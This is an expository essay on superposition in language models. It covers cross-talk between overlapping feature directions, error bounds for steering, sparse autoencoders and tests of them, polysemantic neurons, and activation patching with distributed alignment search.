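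Even "remove feature 1" is ambiguous in this plane. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1. Subtracting a full unit of w₁ leaves exactly w₂, which gives feature 2 a reading of 1 and feature 1 a reading of −0.5. Projecting out w₁ subtracts only half a unit, because the initial reading of feature 1 is 0.5, and leaves feature 2 with a reading of 0.75. The projection brings the reading of feature 1 to zero, but that reading is −0.5 when feature 1 is absent and feature 2 is present at strength 1.

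A network can also store a feature along one direction and read it along another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses "cat" and "happy" as example features. If the earlier pair of arrows at 60 degrees stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.5, 0.87), the readout directions are (1, −0.58) for "cat" and (0, 1.15) for "happy". Each is perpendicular to the direction that stores the other feature. Steering along the storage direction of "cat" raises the reading of "cat" by 1 and doesn't change the reading of "happy". Steering along the readout direction of "cat" raises the reading of "cat" by 1.33 and lowers that of "happy" by 0.67. A probe learns a readout direction, so steering along that direction can change other concepts even if the probe detects its own concept perfectly.

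When a model has more features than dimensions, reading features out along different directions from those used to store them cannot eliminate cross-talk. Perfect separation would require the matrix of dot products between readout and storage directions to be the identity matrix, which has rank n for n features. Directions in m dimensions can only produce a matrix of rank m or less, and here m is smaller than n.

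Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether off-target effects grow with overlap by editing the input word vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models. They computed directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, by averaging the differences between pairs of opposite words. They then moved a word's vector along one scale, by 35% of its length, and asked the model which of two opposite adjectives it associated more with the word. For example, making "winter" more beautiful also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across the scales, the off-target effects were proportional to the cosine similarity between the directions.

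This fits the cross-talk formula but is weak evidence for superposition, because twenty-eight directions would easily fit at right angles in a space with more than a thousand dimensions. The overlaps also resembled the associations in people's ratings of the same words. For example, people also tend to rate soft things as kind. When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the space to remove correlations between directions, agreement with the human ratings fell by about 20%. Some overlap therefore seems to be part of what the model has learned about the words, and a researcher who removes it may test a slightly different concept.

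### Why many small overlaps matter

Overlaps of one half are unusually large. A language model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for very many directions that are almost perpendicular. Shi and colleagues give two classical limits on how close to perpendicular they can be. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, with n greater than m, the largest overlap satisfies the Welch bound:

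maxᵢ≠ⱼ |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The second limit concerns the squared overlaps of all the features with one another:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

The second limit follows from the table of all the dot products, G = WᵀW. Its diagonal contains n ones, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them can differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when m of them equal n/m, so it is at least n²/m. This sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table, so subtracting the n ones on the diagonal gives the limit. The three arrows in the plane meet both limits exactly.

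Miller and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions, which here had 65,536 entries. For this many unit directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest overlap is at least about 0.02. That is small, but the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to at least 27 on average, compared with 1 for the feature's squared overlap with itself. So if we steer one feature by one unit, the unintended changes to the other features' readings, taken together as a vector, are typically about five times as long as the intended change.

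Whether this error matters depends on how many readings the next layer combines. A neuron that responds to a single unrelated feature receives an error of about 0.02, but one that adds up thousands of readings could receive a large error if the errors happen to have the same sign. The adversarial attacks on toy networks exploited this kind of accumulation.

Errors also accumulate when several features are active at once. Suppose all the overlaps have size 0.02 and random signs. With 20 features active at strength 1, the interference in any one reading is typically about 0.09, or about 0.4 if all the signs are the same. With 100 active features, these rise to about 0.2 and 2. A dictionary this crowded can still work because a typical error of 0.09 is tolerable when a present feature should read 1 and an absent one should read 0.

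Choosing a better linear readout has limited benefit. Shi and colleagues calculate that, when the directions are spread as evenly as possible and the features are uncorrelated, the squared error of the tied readout is n/m times that of the best linear readout, or 28 times for this dictionary. But the best linear readout here is just the tied one multiplied by m/n, or about 0.035. It lowers the error by shrinking every reading, so false readings stay just as large relative to true ones.

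Garg and colleagues proved a more general result about the width a network needs. Suppose that at most k of the n features are active at a time, with strengths between −1 and 1, and that every reading must be correct to within a fixed tolerance ε. Keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough, because the errors from k features then add up to less than ε. Random directions achieve this at a width that grows as k² log n. Garg and colleagues showed that no choice of storage and readout directions can do much better, because the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(n/k). Doubling the number of simultaneously active features therefore requires nearly four times the width. A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activation needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions, but takes far more computation than a dot product. These guarantees cover every possible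 combination of k features, and a network that only has to be right on average may need less width.

### A bound on the error in the output

So far the errors have been in readings of features. The main theorem of Miller and colleagues connects them to the model's output. They compare a model with an ideal system that has no interference, where both start from the same feature strengths f. In the ideal system, the output probabilities depend on Af, where the matrix A holds the effect of each feature on each output. The model stores the features as h = Wf and reads them with a tied readout, which gives Gf, so its output probabilities depend on AGf. They then raise one feature by δ in both and measure the squared distance between the two lists of output probabilities. If D is the expected value of this distance, averaged over the choice of feature, then

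D ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)f‖² + ½‖A‖² δ²(n − 1)μ

Both terms contain ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector, which measures how strongly the output can respond to the features. The matrix G − I contains only the overlaps between different features, so the first term comes from interference that exists before any intervention. The second term comes from the intervention and grows with the square of its size. μ is the average squared overlap between two different features, so (n − 1)μ is the sum of one feature's squared overlaps with all the others, averaged over features. This average must be at least 27 for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions.

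The proof starts with the inputs to the final probability calculation after the edit, which differ by A(G − I)(f + δeⱼ), where eⱼ has a one in the position of the edited feature and zeros elsewhere. The softmax function, which turns these inputs into probabilities, at least halves any distance between them, so squaring gives a factor of ¼. Separating the contributions of f and δ introduces a factor of 2, which leaves the ½ in both terms.

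If K features are active, chosen at random, with independent strengths that have mean zero and variance σ², the bound simplifies to

D ≤ ½‖A‖² (n − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²)

With 20 active features of variance 1 and an edit of one unit, existing interference contributes 20 times as much to the bound as the edit does. D therefore mostly measures how far the model was from the ideal before the edit, and only partly what the intervention disturbed.

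For a dictionary of this size, the bound is also too loose to be informative. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities cannot exceed 2. Since (n − 1)μ is at least 27, the second term alone exceeds 2 once ‖A‖δ is greater than about 0.4. Any edit that moves the softmax inputs by half a unit is above that threshold, so the inequality holds whatever the model does. In a simulation with 12 directions in 8 dimensions, Miller and colleagues found that the mismatch was smaller when the directions overlapped less, but they report that the bounds were not tight.

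The theorem's assumptions limit what we can conclude about real models. The theorem requires features to add linearly and the readout to be tied, but a real layer has its own weights and could read along directions that avoid some of the interference. It also assumes that the features are exogenous, meaning that nothing in the system causes them, including other features. In a real model, a feature for "the text is in French" could legitimately activate one for "the text mentions Paris" in a later layer. Finally, the modelled output depends on the readings through a single matrix and a softmax, while an edit in the middle of a transformer passes through many nonlinear layers before reaching the output.

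An upper bound on the error also cannot prove that overlap does harm, since the true error may be far smaller. Miller and colleagues write that interventions on one of several non-orthogonal features "inevitably spill over to others". This is true of tied readings, but the output need not change. In the plane with three arrows, steering along w₁ lowers the readings of features 2 and 3 by the same amount, so an output that depends only on the difference between those two stays the same. Experiments are needed to find out whether reducing overlap makes interventions cleaner in a language model, and Miller and colleagues also ran some.

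### Filters and unfamiliar combinations

A good objection to this argument is that a network trained to tolerate interference on ordinary inputs might also tolerate a little more from an intervention. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, sparsity and the ReLU limited how much interference increased the loss.

We can test the reply on the three arrows by applying a ReLU to each reading. Before any intervention, this recovers all three features exactly. After projecting out w₁, the readings become 0, 0.75 and 0. The ReLU has removed the false reading of feature 3 but cannot restore what feature 2 has lost. After steering, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. After setting the second neuron to zero, they are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so feature 3 now appears to be present. The ReLU corrects only negative interference with absent features, which is why Elhage and colleagues call negative interference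 "free" only when a single feature is active. Garg and colleagues found that giving each linear readout a bias and an activation function, as a neuron has, does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can hold. Their result concerns a guarantee for all sparse inputs, so these additions may help more on typical inputs.

A more basic problem with the argument from sparsity is that it applies only to inputs that nobody has interfered with. If two independent features are each active on 5% of inputs, both are active on 0.25% of them. If a researcher steers the first feature on every input, both are active on 5%, twenty times as often. Some of these combinations may never occur naturally. Toy networks tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together, which does no harm until somebody activates both.

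Interventions are often large as well. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Take the dictionary of 65,536 directions again, with overlaps of 0.02 that are randomly positive or negative, and 20 features active at strength 1. Suppose that readings below 0.3 have no effect on the next layer. On an ordinary input, fewer than one absent feature in a thousand reaches this cutoff. If we multiply one active feature by 15, its overlaps alone shift each absent feature's reading by about 0.3, upward in about half the cases, and roughly a quarter of all absent features reach the cutoff.

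Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before a module reads it. Here this would divide all the readings by about 3.5, which removes most of the false ones but also lowers the readings of the other 19 active features to about 0.29, just below the cutoff. This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real overlaps or cutoffs, but it shows that a filter suited to ordinary inputs can fail after a large edit, either by letting false features through or by blocking real ones.

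Grant and colleagues compared three common kinds of intervention and found that each produced activations outside the model's normal range. This is hard to avoid for geometric reasons. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. They proved that something similar happens for almost any shape if one patches enough pairs of activations.

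They also constructed a small network in which an intervention gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. The network has four inputs and three ReLU units, and it outputs class A if the units' total is positive. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), while class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for every natural example of either class. To change the output from B to A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at zero, the third rises to 0.5, and the network outputs A. The intervention therefore works only through a unit that is inactive for natural examples of A.

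The same activation can also have effects that a test does not reveal. When Grant and colleagues added a third class and a signal from the surrounding context, the patched network still output A if this signal was below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it switched to the third class, which no natural input would have triggered at that level. But an unnatural activation leaves the output unchanged if the intervention moves it only in directions that do not affect later layers. An unnatural activation may also invalidate a claim about one of the model's neurons without affecting a claim about its overall behaviour.

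Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this problem in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts, so that they knew which interventions depended on them. They then trained a method to find a direction that switched the model's choice between "he" and "she". Between 81% and 100% of its successes relied mainly on planted pathways of the kinds that show up as unusual activity in individual units. Methods that search for an effective intervention will apparently use such a pathway if one exists.

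The results for unmodified models were more reassuring. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of the successes on a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects depended on such neurons. Overall, these results are evidence against the idea that most interventions work by accident. But the check often misses cases where every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, and interference between overlapping features could easily take that form. Liu and Chen also measured whether an intervention produced its intended answer by an unnatural route, not how many other concepts it changed.

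### Why cosine similarity between activations can mislead

A researcher might hope to check an intervention by comparing activations. If the activation after the edit is close to the original, or to one from a natural input, surely little else has changed? The usual measure is cosine similarity. If two inputs have feature strengths f and f′, the dot product of their activations is

h·h′ = fᵀGf′

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* to show that such comparisons mix the features that are present with the overlaps in G. If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length one, G is the identity matrix and the product compares only the features. In superposition, the product also counts overlaps between features that the inputs do not share.

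In the three-arrow example, an input with features 1 and 2 at equal strength has an activation that points exactly away from w₃. Its cosine similarity with an input that contains only feature 3 is therefore −1, although the two inputs share no features and should score 0. Cosine similarity also fails to distinguish two of the interventions in the earlier table. Steering by w₁ and setting the second neuron to zero both leave an activation whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.5. Yet feature 2 still reads higher than feature 3 after steering, while zeroing the neuron makes it impossible to tell which of the two was present.

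Superposition distorts comparisons between networks in the same way. Liu and colleagues considered two networks that represent the same n uncorrelated features in m dimensions, each along independently chosen random directions. When m is much smaller than n, two standard scores that compare the networks' patterns of similarity across many inputs are roughly m/n. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, this would be about 0.03, even though the features are identical and, if sparse enough, fully recoverable. In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs with identical features had compressed them more.

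Distance from natural activations does not reliably identify bad interventions either. On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen tried to identify interventions that succeeded for the wrong reason, through planted pathways, by measuring how far each edited activation was from its nearest natural neighbour. This did worse than chance in all four models because those interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful ones.

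## Observations of trained language models

Researchers don't have a complete list of any language model's features, so they have looked for indirect signs of superposition. They have examined what single neurons respond to, fitted large dictionaries of directions to activations, compared models of different widths, and perturbed activations to see the effect on later layers.

### Neurons that share phrases

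*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It used sparse probes to study seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses the single neuron that best predicts some property of the text.

Two-token phrases such as "social security" seemed a likely place to find superposition. The phrase means something different from either word alone, so a model benefits from recognising it as a unit. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and even the common ones probably far outnumber the neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such phrases, looking for neurons that responded to the two words together but not to either word in other pairs.

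Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a broader sample of text they responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who checked only those 20 would have missed almost everything else it responds to.

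Three neurons in one early layer responded to "social security", and each also responded to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Yet the sum of the three separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. For example, if each neuron reaches 1 on "social security" and 2 on some other phrase, a different one for each neuron, then no single neuron's strength identifies "social security", but the sum is 3 for that phrase and only 2 for each of the others. This scheme suits phrases because only one pair of tokens can end at any given position, so two phrases never activate the same neurons at the same time, which is the most favourable form of sparsity.

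Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the models' weights. In an idealised design for detecting many phrases with few neurons, each neuron has large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so it stays off unless the right inputs occur together. They found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to have one meaning, such as "this text is in French". Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, and barely affected other text. Real models therefore seem to contain both neurons in superposition and neurons with a single meaning, as the toy networks did at intermediate sparsity.

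The researchers who studied the "social security" neurons believed these were the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. Shi and colleagues point out that the tests on phrases do not exclude a combination of simpler properties. For example, a model might detect a living female footballer with three neurons, one each for "living", "female" and "plays football", none of which would be in superposition. The study also tested only 21 phrases, far fewer than the number of neurons in a layer, so it did not show that a layer holds more features than it has neurons.

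### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only properties that researchers have labeled. Since 2023, much work on superposition in language models has instead used sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder does the reverse of Elhage and colleagues' toy network. It expands an activation into many numbers, most of them zero, and then compresses them back to the original size.

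Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations h at one layer. The encoder turns each activation into a longer list z:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

Each row of U, with its bias and ReLU, works like a neuron. The dictionary D then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a direction, and the corresponding entry of z gives the amount of it to add. The vector c is a constant offset. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to reduce the loss

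L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity rule, which penalises active entries, and λ sets its weight. The columns of D usually have length one, because otherwise training could lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.

This penalty falls when active entries shrink, even if they don't reach zero, so the autoencoder underestimates how strongly features are present. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each activation, BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

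The plane with three arrows at 120 degrees shows what the method should achieve when the arrows are both the rows of U and the columns of D, with no biases. The entries of z are then the same ReLU readings as before: 1, 0 and 0 for concept A alone, and ½, ½ and 0 for A and B together. The dictionary rebuilds the activation for A exactly from a single entry, but rebuilds the activation for A and B together at only half the correct length, so this method also depends on sparsity.

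The researcher chooses the number of dictionary entries, which is often 16 to 64 times the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues also list much larger dictionaries, including one with 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million of the entries in the Claude dictionary ever became active.

If activations are sums of a few directions from a set larger than the number of dimensions, as superposition proposes, a large dictionary should be able to rebuild them from a few entries, and those entries should make sense to people. Researchers have found entries for DNA sequences, legal terms and many other recognisable topics. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) describe the success of sparse autoencoders, which learn such dictionaries, as the chief evidence that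 language models use superposition, but they call this evidence indirect.

One reason for caution is that much of what the method appears to find is built into it. The researcher sets the size of the dictionary, and the sparsity rule forces most entries to zero, so any set of activations will yield some sparse description that uses more directions than dimensions. Such a description is evidence of superposition only if it is better, or more meaningful, than one would get without finding the model's real features.

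### Patterns in random directions

People find meaning in arbitrarily chosen directions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a 2018 language model that produces a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence. They picked a coordinate of this vector, collected the ten sentences in one dataset with the highest values, and asked two annotators to look for a pattern. They repeated this with random directions, and also gave the annotators sets of ten random sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were random.

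| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

The patterns also changed with the dataset. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a set of online questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking documents, cards or radios out of cases and pockets. Across the four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate.

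Bolukbasi and colleagues say this is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the outermost group changes from one dataset to another. Their "neurons" are coordinates of an output vector, and there is less reason to expect these to be special than the neurons of an MLP. The result for random directions shows that a convincing list of top examples is weak evidence that a model uses a direction.

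Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to dictionaries. They trained autoencoders on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 entries for 2,304 dimensions. For comparison, they trained others whose dictionary directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. They compared the two on four common measures:

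| Measure | What it tests | Ordinary training | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in activations the dictionary rebuilds | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | Whether a short description of an entry predicts which passages activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | Whether the best single entry predicts a concept such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
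| Causal editing | Whether changing entries alters one fact about a subject and leaves its other facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted dictionaries come surprisingly close, but the restriction still left them plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

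A stricter version, which kept the dictionary directions fixed, gives a cleaner comparison. Explained variance fell to 0.58, and the causal editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. On probing, however, the fixed dictionary matched the ordinary one at one sparsity level, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance. Ordinary training therefore learns something that random directions lack, although some popular measures hardly detect it.

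One experiment tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. The activations had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and the autoencoders were given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three only 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

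Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the measures and do not conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless. The artificial data are especially informative about superposition because their features were in superposition by design. Most autoencoders failed to find those features but still rebuilt the activations fairly well. A dictionary's entries are therefore a poor guide to how many features a model has, or which ones.

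### Loss and the width of a model

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for signs of superposition in how error falls as models grow. They began with a version of the toy network in which some features are more common than others. They could make the network store only the most common features or nearly all of them by adjusting a training term that shrinks or lengthens the feature vectors.

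When a network stores only the most common features, its loss depends on how often the features it drops occur. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵅ, with α above 1, the loss in m dimensions falls roughly as 1/mᵅ⁻¹. A network that stores every feature makes errors through interference, and its squared error is proportional to the squared overlaps between the features' directions. For many directions spread through m dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling m should halve the loss. In the toy networks, this held for many frequency distributions, as long as the frequencies did not fall too steeply.

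The two cases give very different predictions for language. Token frequencies follow a curve with α close to 1, so a model that dropped the rarer tokens should improve very slowly with width. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After allowing for a part of the loss that does not depend on size, they found that the rest fell with width m as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the prediction for strong superposition.

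Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the output head, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token, and treated each token as a feature. A typical head has more than 50,000 rows, one for each token, in at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows cannot all be perpendicular. A model could avoid overlap by giving most tokens a row of zeros, but they found that real models do not do this. They measured an average squared overlap of about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Random directions would give the same average, so it is little evidence of how training arranges the tokens.

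The link to the loss is even less direct, because larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and the theory does not cover errors in the layers' processing. Liu and colleagues suggest that these errors fall at a similar rate, but they did not test this. They also mention a rival theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m because wider networks average out more noise, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs. Their results are good evidence that tokens overlap at the output. However, experimenters usually intervene in earlier layers and on concepts that are not single tokens, and the study did not measure overlap there.

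### A test for error correction

Other studies disturb overlapping features and measure how the model responds. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) steered two small models along one dictionary direction and found that the output shifted towards concepts with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the prediction that networks computing with overlapping features respond more readily to a change along one feature's direction than to a change along a mixture of several. The prediction follows because such a network must keep removing interference, as in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues.

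Researchers rotated the residual stream activation near the start of Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same. They then measured how far the residual stream moved in the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. Small rotations had almost no effect, but the effect grew rapidly with larger ones. For each pair of directions, they set a threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction and recorded how large a rotation was needed to cross it, first towards each direction alone and then towards mixtures of the two.

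Let X and Y be the pushes needed along each direction alone, and let x and y be the two components of a mixed push that just reaches the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the curve

(x/X)ᵖ + (y/Y)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, mixing the two directions makes no difference after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger push than either direction alone. As p grows without limit, the model responds only when one of the two components reaches its own threshold.

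The candidate feature directions came from three sources. The first was a set of 33 contrastive directions, each the average difference in activations between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These covered concepts such as gender and wealth, as well as natural and programming languages. The second was the 33 most active entries of a sparse autoencoder, and the third was MELBO, a method that searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers. The controls included random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and average differences between randomly paired prompts.

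| Directions | Average p | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Autoencoder entries | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The last column follows from the equation. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone. The effect is small, but it appeared in every variation of the experiment, including tests on five other language models, with contrastive directions giving an average p between 2.24 and 2.63. As the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2.

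The measured values of p may be too low if the candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4. It dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the candidate directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

The exponent matters because p = 2 cannot favour a large set of overlapping features. The response then depends on a sum of squares, dᵀAd, where d is a direction and A is a fixed matrix. In m dimensions, A has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so it cannot single out more than m directions. Even with fewer features, some mixtures of the most sensitive ones would produce a larger response than the least sensitive feature alone. Values of p above 2 do not have this limitation.

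These results do not show that the model has more features than dimensions. Like the 28 scales of Kozlowski and colleagues, the 33 contrastive directions are too few to require overlap, and the researchers used only pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1. A network that gave every feature its own dimension could also respond to each one separately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that the resistance to small changes might come from general robustness, or from a tendency to pull activations back towards their normal range, rather than from error correction. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so they consider p > 2 necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

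For causal experiments, the resistance to small changes matters more than the exact exponent. It suggests that later layers of real models can tolerate small false readings, but it is not evidence that they can tolerate the large edits experimenters often make.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition if the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes. This is a possible explanation for polysemantic neurons in an MLP but not the most natural one, because training with a nonlinear function favors features that line up with neurons.

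A neuron can also end up representing several features by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random initial weights may make the same neuron the best starting point for two features. Training then strengthens both, and noise or a pressure towards sparse activations can keep them together. Spare neurons don't prevent this. If each of 1,000 features independently settled on one of 2,000 neurons at random, about 180 neurons would end up with two or more features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also discusses the possibility that training spreads a feature over several neurons for redundancy, which makes features more likely to share neurons.

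If features share neurons by accident in a network with room for all of them, some arrangement without sharing performs just as well, so a training penalty on shared neurons should barely raise the loss. In superposition, the same penalty should force the network to drop features and raise the loss substantially, as happened in the toy networks. The comparison would be imperfect because a penalty can also disrupt training in other ways.

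Features should share dimensions less in a wider layer whether the sharing comes from superposition or happens by accident, so a decrease alone does little to show which explanation is right. Once the layer has a dimension for every feature, superposition should become unnecessary, while accidental sharing should persist. Nobody knows how wide a language model would have to be to reach that point.

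The most direct evidence of superposition would be a layer that represents more features than it has neurons. Each MLP layer of the smallest Pythia model has about 2,000 neurons. Suppose researchers labelled 5,000 phrases and showed that a single decoder could recover every one of them from one layer, with a stated accuracy. Rotated axes and accidental sharing could not explain this result if the phrases were separate features rather than combinations of a smaller set. The researchers would also need to repeat the test on an untrained copy of the model, because a random layer can make many combinations of its inputs readable. They would then need to show by intervention that later layers use the phrases. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much superposition and the alternative explanations each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

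## Experiments that swap directions and subspaces in language models

Researchers can use activation patching to test a precise hypothesis about where a model stores a concept. These experiments measure how cleanly they can change one concept in a real model, but several of the difficulties revealed so far have little to do with superposition.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about how the language model solves a task, as a small causal model with a few named variables. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a small model correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, which also consist of many small variables that interact in complicated ways. The small model is correct if intervening on one of its variables always has the same effect on the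 output as intervening on the matching part of the network.

An interchange intervention tests whether part of a network holds a given variable from a small causal model. The researcher patches that part's activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, then makes the same swap in the causal model to predict the output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches that prediction.

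Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two hidden units. The network decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both true, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right. Suppose our hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping the first input should give (1, 1), so the output should be "true". But after we copy h₁ from the source, h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails. It fails only on this pair, however. The other 15 possible pairs of base and source all give the predicted output, so an accuracy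 of 94% would not have shown that h₁ holds the first input.

The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden activation back, its coordinates are x₁ and x₂, and every swap gives the predicted result. The original failure came from a poor choice of axes, not from superposition, because two variables fit at right angles in two dimensions.

### Learning which subspace to swap

A layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions, so nobody can find the right rotation by hand. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns it. The researcher chooses a number of dimensions k for the variable and starts with k perpendicular directions of length one. If these are the rows of a matrix R, h is the base activation and g is the source activation, the swap produces

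h′ = h + RᵀR(g − h)

This replaces the part of h that lies in the chosen subspace and keeps the rest. The network continues from h′, and gradient descent adjusts R to make the predicted output more likely while the network's weights stay fixed. After training on many pairs, the researcher measures accuracy on new ones. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

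Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a small network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and decides whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" are both true or both false. They found separate subspaces for the two equalities, with 100% accuracy. They also reached 100% with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They hypothesized that the model contains a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

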